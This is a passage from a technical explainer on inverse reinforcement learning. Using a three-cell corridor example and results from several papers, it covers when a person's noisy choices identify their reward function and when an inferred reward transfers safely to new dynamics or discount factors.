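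In the original corridor, each move has only one possible result, so redistribution can only alter rewards for transitions that never happen. The reward for jumping straight from A to C could be a million without affecting the observed actions. This doesn't matter until the dynamics change, for example because someone builds a shortcut from A to C.

This ambiguity disappears if the reward depends only on the state and the action, as in Cao and colleagues' theorem, because there is nothing to redistribute.

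### Why nothing else is left open

Skalse and Abate prove that two reward functions produce the same Boltzmann-rational policy if and only if some combination of potential shaping and S′-redistribution turns one into the other. The same is true for maximum causal entropy policies. Both results hold for all dynamics, discount factors and noise levels, provided the observer knows them.

For the Boltzmann-rational model the proof is short. The exponential formula gives the same probabilities for two sets of Q-values only if they differ, within each state, by the same amount for every action. Call this amount B(s), so that Q₁∗(s, a) = Q₂∗(s, a) + B(s). The best values then also differ by B(s). The expected reward of an action is its Q-value minus the discounted value of what follows, so

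E[R₁(s, a, s′)] = E[R₂(s, a, s′)] + B(s) − γ E[B(s′)]

The added terms are potential shaping with Φ = −B. After that shaping, R₁ and R₂ have the same expected reward for every state and action, so they can differ only by S′-redistribution. The argument for maximum causal entropy is nearly the same, because adding B(s) to every Q^soft in a state also raises the softened maximum there by B(s).

The two models can infer different rewards from the same policy, even though the ambiguity around each answer has the same form. They agree for the 80% walker because their formulas differ by the logarithm of the probability of the most likely action, which is the same in every cell, so the difference is a constant.

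Skalse and colleagues show that an observer who sees people's actions, but isn't told their policy, also can't determine the rewards of transitions that are unreachable from the starting states. This gap is smaller for a noisy chooser, who eventually tries everything, than for a perfect optimiser, who may never enter states that others could easily reach. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) extends the result for entropy-regularised choosers to very general spaces of states and actions, including continuous ones. For a fixed environment and starting distribution, it again finds only two ambiguities, potential shaping and changes to rewards on events of probability zero.

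### When the remaining ambiguity is harmless

Whether an ambiguity matters depends on how the reward will be used. Skalse and Abate define the invariance partition of a behavioural model by grouping all reward functions according to the policy they produce. Each group is the feasible set for one policy. They then ask whether a given use of the reward tolerates the ambiguity, meaning that any two rewards in the same group give the same answer.

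For the 80% walker, both columns of rewards lead to the same best policy in this corridor, so we can find that policy without knowing which column is correct. But we do need to know which is correct to tell whether this person enjoys stepping from B into C, because the two rewards for that step differ by 9 units.

Ambiguity in one quantity also carries over to anything computed from it. Q-values depend only on expected rewards, so S′-redistribution leaves them unchanged. If a behavioural model computes choices from Q-values, those choices therefore cannot reveal a redistribution, however realistically the model represents human error.

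Skalse and Abate show, as a corollary of their two theorems, that if the data come from a Boltzmann-rational or maximum causal entropy policy, every reward in the feasible set ranks all policies in the same order as the true reward, and so has the same optimal policies. This is because shaping shifts the value of every policy from a given start by the same amount, and redistribution does not affect values. Starting from C, "always right" is worth −2.2 and "always left" −16.1 to the person who likes walking right. To the person who values C, they are worth 7.8 and −6.1, so the gap is 13.9 for both people.

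The ranking includes flawed policies, which observing optimal behaviour would leave mostly unranked. It also lets a machine do better than the person it learns from. Under either column, the best policy is to go right every time, which is worth about 2.8 more than the person's own error-prone behaviour. That counts as an improvement only if the entropy bonus is a convenient way to describe the person's mistakes. If the person actually wants to be unpredictable, their behaviour is already optimal.

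The corollary holds only if the person chooses by exactly the assumed rule, an assumption Skalse and Abate call unrealistic. Anyone using the inferred reward must also use it with the person's original dynamics and discount factor, since a change in either can make the ambiguity matter. Finally, the observer must know the policy exactly in every state, which no finite record can ensure.

Even with all of this in place, a ranking of policies does not show where the person would rather be. All three cells are equally good places to start for the person who likes walking right, while starting at C is better by 10 units for the person who values C. An observer therefore could not tell from the person's behaviour whether carrying them from A to C would benefit them.

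### Caring a lot or choosing carefully

So far the observer has known the noise level. The exponential formulas contain the reward only in combination with that level, as βQ∗ or Q^soft/λ, so doubling every reward while doubling λ (or halving β) leaves all the probabilities unchanged. With v = 0, the 80% walker's rewards for right and left are −0.223 and −1.609 if λ = 1, but −0.446 and −3.219 if λ = 2. Compared with the first pair, the second describes someone who cares twice as much about going right and has twice the noise level.

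An observer who does not know the noise level therefore cannot determine the scale of the reward either, which adds one free number. *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids* accordingly defines the feasible set under maximum causal entropy as the set of all rewards that explain the policy at some positive noise level. In the corridor, four of the six numbers then remain free.

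Many calculations set λ or β to 1, which is best understood as choosing a unit of reward. One unit is then the difference in total value at which the person chooses the better of two actions 73% of the time.

The choice of unit does not matter for decisions about a single person in a single environment, because multiplying every reward by a positive number does not change the ranking of policies. Skalse and Abate prove that an observer who assumes the wrong β or λ still recovers the right ranking, even if the size of the mistake depends on what the person wants. They also prove that, for both noisy models, this is the only mistake about the rule of choice that always leaves the recovered ranking correct.

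The noise level does have to be the same in every state. A driver may take more care on an icy road because an error there would be worse, or because the conditions make them alert. Someone who assumes constant noise will attribute all the extra care to the stakes, which can distort the ranking.

Scale matters again when there are several people. Two people who both go right 80% of the time may differ greatly in how much they want to, so we can't use their choices to decide which of them should get their way when only one can. Methods that learn from a group often avoid this problem by assumption. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (2026) describes a standard method in which all the demonstrators share one reward and the analyst assigns each of them a value of β before fitting that reward, for example based on how far from optimal each is declared to be. Doubling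 all the β values would only halve the inferred reward, but their ratios matter much more. If one demonstrator's true β is twice another's and the analyst assigns them the same value, the more reliable one will seem to want the same things twice as strongly, and no single reward can fit both.

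## Using an inferred reward in a different environment

Noisy choices can identify how a person ranks every policy, but only for the environment and discount factor under which the person made them. A machine that learns a reward from these choices may have to act in a different environment or plan with a different discount factor. Its actions can then depend on changes to the reward that made no difference to the person's behaviour.

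### A reward for something that never happens

In the original corridor, going right from B always leads to C, so S′-redistribution can give the transition "right from B, landing in A" any reward. The person who wants C has rewards (0, 0, 1). Two false candidates match the true reward everywhere except on this transition, where one gives 1,000 and the other −1,000. Both fit the person's behaviour exactly.

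Suppose the floor in B becomes slippery, so that 1% of attempts to go right end in A. The false candidates raise or lower the expected reward for going right from B by 0.01 × 1,000 = 10, while a step spent in C gives a reward of only 1.

| Reward for "right from B, landing in A" | Best behaviour on the slippery floor | True value of that behaviour, from B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (true) | Goes to C and stays there | 9.0 |
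| 1,000 | Goes to C, steps back to B and tries again | 4.7 |
| −1,000 | Turns back at B and never reaches C | 0 |

A lower chance of slipping would be no safer. If only one attempt in 10,000 failed, a candidate with a reward of 100,000 would have the same effect, and it also fits the behaviour in the original corridor.

The problem also arises with transitions the person makes all the time. Skalse and Abate describe a slippery grid that wraps around at the edges, where each move lands straight ahead or on one of the two neighbouring diagonals, with equal probability. One reward function gives 1 for any landing to the right and −1 for any landing to the left. Another gives −1 for landing straight to the right and 2 for each diagonal on the right, with the signs reversed on the left. Under both, the expected reward is 1 for going right, since (−1 + 2 + 2)/3 = 1, −1 for going left, and 0 for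 going up or down, so they lead to the same behaviour on the slippery grid. On a dry grid, where every move goes straight, a machine maximising the first reward would walk right forever, and one maximising the second would walk left.

### Measuring the distance between rewards

To say how bad such errors can get, we need a measure of how differently two reward functions rank policies. Comparing their values directly doesn't work, because doubling every reward can change the values greatly without changing the ranking. Also, a reward function whose values are all close to zero is almost equal to its negative, yet the two rank all policies in opposite orders.

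Skalse, Farnik and colleagues (2023), in *STARC*, introduced a family of distances that avoid both problems. The name stands for "standardised reward comparison". The version that Skalse and Abate use as their standard has three steps:

1. Among all the rewards that differ from the given one only by potential shaping and S′-redistribution, take the shortest, where the length is the square root of the sum of the squared entries.
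2. Divide it by its length, which removes differences of scale. (If the length is zero, leave it as it is.)
3. Do the same for the other reward, and take half the straight-line distance between the two results.

After the second step, every reward under which some policies are better than others lies on a sphere of radius 1. If the angle between two such rewards is θ, the distance between them is sin(θ/2). The distance is 0 if they rank all policies in the same order, about 0.71 if they are at right angles, and 1 if they rank all policies in opposite orders. A reward under which all policies are equally good is at distance 0.5 from every reward on the sphere.

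In the original corridor, the distance between the two columns of rewards for the 80% walker is 0. The rewards of the people who always go right because they never make mistakes are further apart. The reward of the person who wants C is 0.32 from that of the person who flees A and 0.47 from that of the person who dislikes B. The last two rewards are 0.73 apart, although always going right is optimal for both.

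Skalse and Abate prove that these distances limit how much a person can lose. Suppose someone with the true reward R₁ switches from policy π₁ to policy π₂ because another reward, R₂, ranks π₂ at least as high. Writing J₁(π) for the value of a policy under R₁, and d for the distance between the rewards,

J₁(π₁) − J₁(π₂) ≤ U × (max J₁ − min J₁) × d

The term in brackets is the gap between the best and the worst policy. The constant U depends on the environment and the discount factor but not on the two rewards. Some switch of this kind also loses at least a fixed positive multiple of the same product, which gives a matching lower bound on the worst possible loss. So the worst possible loss is a small share of the gap exactly when the distance is small.

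### Why any change of dynamics is enough

When the choices come from either of the noisy models, all rewards in a feasible set are at distance 0 from each other in the original environment. Skalse and Abate's Theorems 52 and 53 describe what happens to this guarantee when the dynamics change. They apply to every behavioural model in which S′-redistribution leaves the policy unchanged, including all three standard models.

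According to Theorem 52, under any other dynamics, every feasible set contains rewards with different sets of optimal policies. By Theorem 53, the distance between two rewards in the set can be arbitrarily close to 1, the highest value possible, though it may not reach it. Both theorems hold however small the change in dynamics is, even if it affects only one action in one state.

The proof generalises the slippery corridor. Consider an action whose results have changed, and let p(s′) and q(s′) be the old and new probabilities of each next state. We look for rewards x(s′) for the possible results such that

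Σ p(s′) x(s′) = the old expected reward

Σ q(s′) x(s′) = any number we like

Both sets of probabilities add up to 1, so if they differ, neither is a multiple of the other, and the two equations always have a solution. The action's expected reward in the new environment can therefore take any value without changing behaviour in the old one.

If a reward R† has an expected value of zero for every action in the old environment but favours some policies over others in the new one, adding any multiple of R† to the true reward leaves the old behaviour unchanged. In the new environment, a large enough multiple outweighs the true reward. As the multiples grow, the candidates made with positive and negative multiples approach opposite points on the sphere. On the slippery floor, the candidates with multiples of 1,000 and −1,000 are already 0.99 apart.

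If the results of every action in every state have changed in the new environment, one of the rewards that fit the person's behaviour gives every action exactly the negative of its true expected reward there. A machine that maximised this reward would choose the worst possible policy for the person.

The theorems hold for every feasible set, so the problem isn't limited to people with unusual preferences. Skalse and Abate point out that knowing more about the true reward therefore doesn't help unless the observer can also rule out the rival candidates.

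### A different discount factor

A machine may also need to plan with a different discount factor from the person it learned from. Suppose the person's discount factor is γ₁ and the machine's is γ₂. The observer can't rule out potential shaping with γ₁, and we can rewrite the term that it adds to each reward as

γ₁Φ(s′) − Φ(s) = [ γ₂Φ(s′) − Φ(s) ] + (γ₁ − γ₂)Φ(s′)

The part in square brackets is potential shaping with the machine's own discount factor, so it doesn't affect the machine's ranking of policies. The remaining term is a reward of (γ₁ − γ₂)Φ(s′) for arriving in s′. Since Φ can be as large as we like, this term can be too, even if the two discount factors are almost equal.

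Suppose the person who wants C has γ₁ = 0.9 and the machine has γ₂ = 0.89. Let Φ be 1,000 in A and zero elsewhere. The shaping adds 900 to the reward for entering A from B, subtracts 100 for each further step there and subtracts 1,000 for leaving. With the person's discounting, these amounts cancel exactly. The machine gives slightly less weight to the later deductions, so it gains 900 − 0.89 × 100/(1 − 0.89), or about 91, by moving to A and staying there forever. This equals the value of receiving the leftover, 0.01 × 1,000 = 10, at every step.

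Staying in C is worth only about 9 to the machine, so it moves from C to A and stays there. Under the person's true reward, this is worth 1 starting from C, for the single step before the machine leaves, while staying in C would have been worth about 9.1. A machine more patient than the person, with γ₂ = 0.91, would make the same mistake if Φ were −1,000 in A.

Theorems 54 and 55 give the corresponding results for discount factors. They apply whenever potential shaping leaves the policy unchanged, as it does in all three standard models. If γ₁ and γ₂ differ, the feasible set can contain rewards with different optimal policies under γ₂, and the greatest distance within every feasible set is again 1. The only exception is a trivial environment, in which the person's actions never affect where they go next. The person then can't give up a reward now for a larger one later, so the discount factor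 doesn't affect which policies are optimal.

Adding a constant to every reward remains harmless because it adds the same amount at every step, whatever the person does. An observer who knows a reward up to a constant can therefore safely use it with a different discount factor or different dynamics.

### Rewards for states and actions

The theorems concern the worst case over all reward functions, including implausible ones such as a reward of 1,000 for slipping backwards. An observer who has reason to rule out some reward functions may do better than the worst case.

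One restriction is to let the reward depend only on the state and the action. This leaves nothing to redistribute, and Skalse and Abate note that Theorems 52 and 53 then no longer apply. But shaping becomes a problem in its place. Potential shaping itself would still be harmless under new dynamics, but it depends on where the person actually lands. A reward for states and actions has no access to the landing state, so it has to contain the average of the shaping term under the old dynamics. In a new environment, this leaves an extra reward of

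γ ( E_old[Φ(s′)] − E_new[Φ(s′)] )

for each action.

The two columns of rewards for the 80% walker recommend the same policy in the original environment, but different policies if a wall is built between B and C. In both columns, the reward depends only on the cell and the action. Suppose each action keeps its old reward after the wall is built. Under the column for v = 0, the best behaviour in B is to keep pushing right against the wall, at −0.223 per step. Under the column for v(C) = 10, pushing right in B has a reward of −9.223, because it includes a deduction for entering C, so the machine goes back to A instead. In C, it pushes left against the wall forever and receives 8.391 per step, a reward that originally compensated the person for leaving C.

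Inferred rewards are less prone to error when the reward depends only on the state. In the original corridor, a noisy chooser's behaviour determines such a reward up to a constant, so it is safe to use in other environments. The behaviour of someone who never makes mistakes doesn't determine the reward this precisely, as the wall example showed for the four people who always go right.

For discount factors, Skalse and Abate mention candidate reward functions that reward only a single transition. No two of these differ by potential shaping, so Theorems 54 and 55 do not apply. Skalse and Abate add that such restrictions help only if the true reward belongs to the restricted set.

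### Similar environments and limited rewards

Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2024), in *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, prove that a learned reward remains useful when the environment changes slightly, for example from a dry floor to a slightly damp one, if the candidate rewards are limited in size. Their result applies to rewards for states and actions, and to a person who maximises reward plus a bonus for randomness, as in the maximum causal entropy model.

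In such an environment, the changes to the reward that don't affect behaviour form a subspace with one dimension for each state. For the corridor, this is a three-dimensional subspace of the six-dimensional space of rewards. A different environment has its own subspace. If the two coincide, any change that doesn't affect behaviour in the first environment doesn't affect it in the second either. Otherwise, one subspace is tilted relative to the other. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour measure this tilt by principal angles, which extend the angle between two planes to any number of dimensions.

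The smallest principal angle is always zero, because both subspaces contain the constant rewards. The largest, θ, limits the damage. Suppose the observer knows the person's policy exactly, and let D be the greatest distance between any two candidate rewards (an ordinary distance this time, in units of reward). Then a machine that uses any candidate consistent with the policy loses at most

2D² sin²θ / η

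in the new environment, where the loss includes the bonus for randomness. The positive number η depends on the environment and on the form and size of the bonus. The table gives θ for three changes to the original corridor.

| Change to the corridor | Largest principal angle θ | sin²θ |
|---|---|---|
| 1% of attempts to go right from B end in A | 0.3° | 0.00003 |
| Half of attempts to go right from B fail | 14° | 0.06 |
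| Wall between B and C | 48° | 0.56 |

Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour also show that θ is small whenever the transition probabilities are close, so similar dynamics guarantee a small loss. This is compatible with Skalse and Abate's theorems because those theorems allow rewards of any size, which makes D infinite and the bound uninformative.

A similar argument works when the reward also depends on the landing state. If every reward must lie between −1 and 1, a candidate can assign at most 1 to "right from B, landing in A". With a 1% chance of slipping, this adds at most 0.01 to the expected reward for going right.

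But limits of this kind restrict only the absolute amount of reward the person can lose. Someone who wants C very weakly might have rewards of (0, 0, 0.001). For them, an extra 0.01 per attempt is ten times the value of a step in C, the same ratio as in the example with 1,000. The candidates with 1 and −1 for that transition are again 0.99 apart. The machine could waste half of what this person has at stake, although the loss would be tiny in units of reward.

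Some loss is usually unavoidable. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour cite their own earlier result that a reward learned from one person in one environment can't transfer without error to all nearby dynamics, unless the observer restricts candidate rewards to fewer dimensions. Transfer also depends on how much the observer can learn from the original environment. In one of their examples, neither of two actions affects the next state, so a reward for being in one of the states fits the person's behaviour perfectly, and so does its negative.

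### Transfer from a finite record

With a finite record, the observer also has to estimate the policy. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour's full bound has a second term for this, whose constant can grow exponentially with 1/(1 − γ) under the usual entropy bonus. Their guarantees generally weaken as the person becomes less random. They describe their bounds as sufficient conditions for the worst case and leave open how much one could improve them.

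*Reward Transfer from Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hao, van der Laan and colleagues, 2026) studies the estimation problem when the dynamics, the discount factor and the size of the entropy bonus may all change. The analyst first removes the ambiguity by assuming a value for the average reward in each state under a chosen "anchor" policy, which leaves exactly one reward that fits the person's behaviour. Estimating that reward and using it in another environment is then an ordinary statistical problem.

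The obvious method is to estimate the reward in the old environment, then plan in the new one as if the estimate were exact, so any error in the estimate carries over into the planning. Hao and colleagues instead solve the equations for both environments together. The two methods would give the same answer with unlimited data, but in the joint method, small errors in solving the old environment's equations cancel to first order. Other sampling errors remain. Hao and colleagues prove bounds on the loss in the new environment for finite samples, and their results in a sepsis treatment simulator were consistent with the predicted advantage of the joint method. The bounds require that the data, including data from the old environment, cover the situations the new policy will lead to.

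These guarantees depend on the anchor being correct. Suppose the analyst assumes that going left has a reward of zero in every cell of the corridor. The only reward that then fits the 80% walker is 1.386 for each step right, so with the wall in place, the machine pushes right in B. If the person's true rewards are those in the column for v(C) = 10, this is the wrong action, and a longer record would only make the analyst more certain of it.

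*Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Villin, Freihaut and colleagues, 2026) lets the learner choose which of several environments to watch the person in, instead of fixing the missing part of the reward in advance. The paper assumes that the reward is a weighted sum of known features, with bounded weights, and that the noise level is known. After n rounds of demonstrations, the worst loss across the available environments is of order 1/n, up to logarithmic factors. For environments outside that set, the bound falls at the same rate but also contains a bias that more demonstrations do not remove.

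## Observing the same person in several environments

Rewards that fit a person's behaviour equally well in one environment can recommend different behaviour in another. This makes an inferred reward risky to reuse, but it also means that observing the person in both environments can rule out rewards that observing them only in the first could not. Amin and Singh give the examples of a psychologist who rearranges a mouse's maze and an engineer who asks a driver to cross several kinds of terrain.

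### What a new layout can settle

Amin and Singh call two rewards behaviourally equivalent if they have the same optimal policies in every environment with the same states. They prove that rewards that depend only on the state are equivalent exactly when one is a positive multiple of the other plus a constant. No experiment can tell such rewards apart, which Amin and Singh call representational unidentifiability. They include the zero reward in this category. All other ambiguity is experimental unidentifiability, where the rewards fit what the person has done so far but would lead to different behaviour in another environment.

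The person who wants C, with rewards (0, 0, 1), and the person who avoids A, with rewards (−1, 0, 0), may both always go right in the original corridor. Suppose a wall now separates B from C and a new door connects A to C, so that the only way from B to C is through A.

| Cell | Left leads to | Right leads to |
|---|---|---|
| A | C (door) | B |
| B | A | B (wall) |
| C | C (wall) | A (door) |

In B, the person who wants C now goes left, because reaching C by the detour is worth 8.1 and staying in B is worth nothing. The person who wants to avoid A stays in B, because passing through A is worth −0.9. A single choice in B is therefore enough to tell them apart. This test would be less reliable with the wall but no door, because the person who wants C might then stay in B too.

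The detour also rules out (−1, 0, 0.001), which fits the behavior in the original corridor even if the observer sees every optimal action. But it does not distinguish the person who wants C from the one who dislikes B, since both leave B and go through A to C. To tell them apart, the observer has to find out how bad B is compared with A and C.

### Finding every reward with a few dozen environments

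Amin and Singh give an algorithm for an observer who can create any dynamics. They assume that the person is a perfect optimiser, the reward depends only on the state, and the observer sees the person's choice in every state.

The observer first looks for the best state. They group the states into pairs and give the person two actions in each state, one that stays there and one that moves to the other state in the pair. The person's choice shows which of the two states has the higher reward. One environment can hold all the pairs, so each environment halves the number of candidates. The observer finds the worst state in the same way.

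The person can then never leave the best or worst state. In every other state, the person can either stay or take a gamble that leads to the best state with probability p and to the worst state otherwise. On a scale where the worst reward is 0 and the best is 1, staying is optimal if the state's reward is at least p, and gambling is optimal if it is at most p. The observer changes p after each choice, halving the range in which the reward can lie.

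For the person who dislikes B, with rewards (0, −5, 1), C is best and B is worst. In A, they turn down a 50% chance of C and then a 75% chance, but accept an 87.5% chance. The reward in A must therefore lie between 0.75 and 0.875 on the scale where B is 0 and C is 1, and its true value is 5/6, or about 0.833. The person who wants C would have accepted the 50% chance.

With a million states, finding the best state takes 20 environments and finding the worst takes at most 20 more. Ten rounds of gambles then place every other reward within an interval about a thousandth wide. Each round takes only one environment, because p can differ between states. In general, the number of environments is of order log(d/ε) for d states and a permitted error of ε. It is so small because each environment shows the person's choice in every state. The observer therefore has to see many more choices than environments,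 up to a million per environment in this example.

### Choosing from a limited set

Amin and Singh consider it unrealistic that an observer could arrange any dynamics at all. Someone studying a mouse in a maze can put up walls but cannot make a step to the left take the mouse to a random corner. For an observer with a fixed list of possible environments, they propose a greedy rule. The observer calculates the smallest volume of the feasible set that the person's behaviour could eliminate in each environment, then uses the environment where this minimum is largest.

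The greedy rule performs well because experiments have diminishing returns. A given result never eliminates more from a feasible set than from a larger set containing it. Amin and Singh prove that if the initial volume is at most V, n ln(V/ε) greedy choices eliminate at least as much volume, to within ε, as the best possible strategy could guarantee with n choices.

They tested an approximate version in the 10 × 10 mazes described earlier, where the best single-maze method had an error of more than 5 on its worst cell. After 25 mazes, the greedy rule had reduced this error to 0.27, compared with 0.97 for the better of two methods that picked mazes at random. The greedy rule reached 0.97 after only 16 mazes. The random methods seemed to have stopped improving, perhaps because they had already obtained the information that typical random mazes could provide.

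*Environment Design for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022), by Thomas Kleine Buening, Victor Villin and Christos Dimitrakakis, gives an example using a maze with three goal states. In the original maze and all the random ones, the expert's best route led to the goal in the top right corner, so the learner never found the other two. Adding more random mazes did not reveal all three either. The designed mazes made the expert visit a goal that was still missing from the learner's estimate, and the learner had located all three after three rounds.

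### The same rewards with less patience

Noisy choosers reveal much more per environment, and two environments are often enough. Cao and colleagues proved this for the maximum causal entropy model, in which a policy determines the reward once the value of each state is known. If the same reward lies behind two policies, then for every state and action

λ log π₁(a | s) + v₁(s) − γ₁ E₁[v₁(s′)] = λ log π₂(a | s) + v₂(s) − γ₂ E₂[v₂(s′)]

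The subscripts refer to the two environments, which may differ in their dynamics, their discount factor or both. With n states and k actions, these are nk linear equations in 2n unknown values. If the environments differ enough, the equations determine the values, and therefore the reward, up to a constant. If the equations have no solution, no single reward explains both policies.

Two very different sets of rewards could explain why the 80% walker goes right four times out of five in every cell when γ = 0.9. This is how often people with these rewards would go right with γ = 0.5:

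| Person | In A | In B | In C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Likes walking right (v = 0) | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| Values C (v(C) = 10) | 69% | 3% | 5% |

The second person gets a reward of 8.391 for moving out of C and −9.223 for moving into it from B. When they give less weight to the future, they usually take the immediate reward for leaving C and then rarely return.

Cao and colleagues describe the two policies as coming from two agents with the same reward and different discount factors. An experimenter could get the same effect with one person by ending the session at random. Someone with γ = 0.9 who knows that the session has a 4 in 9 chance of ending after each step, whatever they do, should act as if γ were 0.9 × 5/9 = 0.5.

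Cao and colleagues added a second policy to their numerical test, with a discount factor of 0.25 instead of 0.95. The algorithm then consistently recovered the true reward up to a constant, and its errors were about a tenth as large as before.

### When two environments differ enough

Cao and colleagues state the exact requirement as a condition on all possible value functions, which is difficult to check. Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022) turned it into a calculation in *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. For each action a, they place the matrices I − γ₁P_a and I − γ₂P′_a side by side, where P_a and P′_a are the transition probability matrices in the two environments, and then stack the resulting blocks for all actions. The reward is identifiable up to a constant if and only if the stacked matrix has rank 2n − 1.

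The columns on the left span the changes to the reward that don't affect behaviour in the first environment, and those on the right do the same for the second. Each set has n dimensions. The rank is the number of dimensions they span together, which is 2n minus the number they share. Both sets always include adding the same constant to every reward. A rank of 2n − 1 means they share nothing else, so any other change to the reward would affect behaviour in at least one of the two environments.

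The corridor has three cells, so the rank has to be 5. The table shows the results when the observer watches a noisy chooser in the original corridor and one other environment.

| Second environment | Rank | Numbers still free, apart from a constant |
|---|---|---|
| Sticky floor in B | 4 | 1 |
| Wall between B and C | 4 | 1 |
| Detour through A | 5 | 0 |
| Original layout with γ = 0.5 | 5 | 0 |

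Neither the sticky floor nor the wall changes how the person gets into or out of A. Lowering the reward for entering A and raising it for staying there and for leaving, by amounts that cancel after discounting, therefore has no effect on behaviour in either environment or in the original corridor. The largest principal angle between the original corridor and the one with the wall is 48°, large enough to make transfer between them unsafe, but identification depends on the second-smallest angle, which is zero. The observer could resolve the ambiguity by putting the wall between A and B instead and watching the person again. Rolland and colleagues extend the condition to three environments, where the rank has to be 3n − 1.

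Cao and colleagues also show when changing only the discount factor is enough. The condition is the same one under which a single noisy policy identifies a state-only reward, and the corridor meets it. For one-dimensional linear systems with quadratic rewards, a simple case of the problem Kalman studied, they prove that any two different discount factors are enough.

Even with the correct rank, the observer may need an unrealistic amount of data to learn the reward. If the second discount factor were 0.89 instead of 0.5, the rank would still be 5, but the person who values C would go right 77–79% of the time, compared with 80% for the one who likes walking right. Small errors in the estimated policies would then cause large errors in the inferred reward. Cao and colleagues suggest checking how sensitive the solution is by comparing the system's largest singular value with its second smallest.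 (Singular values measure how much a matrix stretches vectors in different directions.) Rolland and colleagues add that when the observer has only estimated the dynamics, a tiny error can change the rank itself, and they derive a separate condition for that case.

### What no number of environments reveals

Some preferences concern things the person cannot influence. Suppose the state includes the weather, and tomorrow's weather depends only on today's. Someone who hates rain has a lower reward on every rainy day, whatever they do. This lowers the value of every available action by the same amount, so it never affects a choice. Rolland and colleagues prove that in such cases, no number of observed people or environments can identify the reward, even up to a constant. They note that such variables are common in economics and finance, for example in models of stock prices or customer demand.

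The missing information causes no problems as long as no one can control the weather, but someone deciding whether this person would be happier in a drier town would need it.

Knowing that the reward is a weighted sum of a few given features can make it easier to identify, because the observer has fewer numbers to find. Rolland and colleagues adapt the rank condition to this case. They also give a condition under which rewards learned in two environments are safe to use in a third, even if the exact reward is still unknown. In the corridor, after watching the person with and without the wall, the observer still doesn't know the reward for being in A. Not knowing it makes no difference on the sticky floor, but it does in the layout with the detour.

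### Choosing the next environment to watch

The rank condition assumes that the observer knows each policy exactly. An observer with a finite number of demonstrations has to decide which environments to collect them in. Villin and colleagues choose the environments one round at a time.

Each environment has an identifiable subspace, which contains the directions in which changing the weights on the reward's features can affect the person's behaviour there. It excludes potential shaping and rewards in unreachable states. The subspace does not depend on what the person wants, so the learner can compute it before seeing any demonstrations. Together, the subspaces of all the available environments span everything the learner could find out from those environments.

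Even within this joint subspace, some directions are harder to learn about than others. Villin and colleagues measure the information that an environment provides about each direction by the curvature of the best achievable value as the weights change. The learner takes the ratio of this information to what it has already collected, and next observes the person in the environment where the ratio is largest in any direction. The same ratio appears in an upper bound on the loss from using the current estimate in that environment, so the learner chooses the environment where its estimate has the weakest guarantee.

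The ratio depends on the person's true reward, which the learner doesn't know. Villin and colleagues therefore have it cycle through all the environments first, until it has a rough estimate. They prove that the largest loss in any of the available environments is then at most of order

d∗ d_U / (n m)

up to logarithmic factors, after n rounds with m demonstrations each, provided that m is not too large and the warm-up takes up no more than half of the rounds. Here d_U is the dimension of the joint subspace, and d∗ measures how noisy the demonstrations are compared with the information they contain. For a learner that keeps cycling, the analysis gives a similar bound with the number of environments in place of d_U. The guarantee for active choice is therefore better only if there are more environments than dimensions to learn.

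In an environment outside the available set, the bound also contains the bias that more demonstrations do not remove. It is proportional to

g⊥ B²

B is the limit on the size of the weights, and g⊥ measures how strongly behaviour in the new environment depends on directions that none of the available environments reveal. An observer limited to the original corridor, the wall and the sticky floor would face such a bias with the detour.

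### Random worlds and unsolvable mazes

Villin and colleagues tested the method on simulated people who choose exactly as the model assumes, with one demonstration of 100 steps per round. The first test used random worlds with 20 states and 5 actions. The learner had 10 training environments and 100 demonstrations, then had to act in 1,000 unseen environments. In one kind of training set, the environments all differed from each other by similar amounts, while in the other, some were similar to each other and some were very different from all the rest. The table gives the worst loss over the unseen environments, multiplied by 100.

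| Method | Evenly different training set | Unevenly different training set |
|---|---|---|
| Active choice without warm-up | 2.9 | 12.6 |
| Active choice after warm-up | 2.9 | 13.6 |
| Environment design (Buening and colleagues) | 3.3 | 16.5 |
| Cycling through the environments | 3.2 | 19.6 |
| IRL in one environment | 18.2 | 24.4 |
| Copying actions from one environment | 15.1 | 20.0 |
| GAIL, an imitation method, in one environment | 26.6 | 96.1 |
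| RIME, which trains one policy to imitate across environments | 4.9 | 24.5 |

When the environments differed evenly, most of the benefit came from watching the person in several of them, and how the learner chose them hardly mattered. Choosing well helped much more in the uneven set, where cycling was barely better than copying actions from a single environment. The theorem does not explain this advantage, because there were only 10 environments and the reward had 100 weights. Inferring a reward from just one environment was worse than copying in both columns, so having a reward did not by itself make the learner's behaviour transfer better.

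The second test used sets of 100 mazes on a 7 × 7 grid (49 states). The simulated person started in the top left corner and received a reward for waiting in any of three goal cells. Without a warm-up, active choice needed 20 demonstrations to reduce the worst loss to the level that cycling reached with 100. With a warm-up, it caught up with cycling after about 60. The warm-up, which the proof requires, made learning slower in all the maze tests. A version that chose all its mazes in advance, instead of adapting to the demonstrations, did worse than cycling.

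Walls cut off all three goals in about a third of the mazes, and the active rule often chose these mazes. If the person can't reach any goal and all the reachable cells are equally good, a maximum causal entropy chooser picks every action equally often. From this, the learner can infer that none of those cells has a special reward, which would otherwise take many demonstrations to establish. The inference depends on the noise model, because a perfect optimiser with nothing to gain could walk in any pattern, including one that looks purposeful.

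### When the person changes too

These methods assume that the person wants the same things in every environment, knows how each one works, and chooses with a level of noise that the observer knows. If any of these assumptions is false, adding data from a second environment can make the inferred reward less accurate.

Consider a maximum causal entropy chooser who wants C, with rewards (0, 0, 1) and λ = 1. The unfamiliar layout with the detour makes them more careful, so λ falls to 0.5 there. The observer assumes that λ = 1 in both layouts and knows both policies exactly. Up to a constant, only one reward then fits:

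| Cell | Reward for going left | Reward for going right |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | −9 |
| B | 10 | 1 |
| C | 2 | 2 |

The observer would conclude that this person hates stepping from A into B and loves stepping back, although the person cares only about being in C. In a third layout, a ring without walls where every step leads to a neighbouring cell, a machine maximising the inferred reward would go left forever. It would be in C on every third step, when it could be there on every second step.

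The observer would reach the same conclusion if the person's noise stayed the same but C was worth twice as much to them in the new layout, perhaps because of the novelty. Halving the noise and doubling the reward have exactly the same effect on choices.

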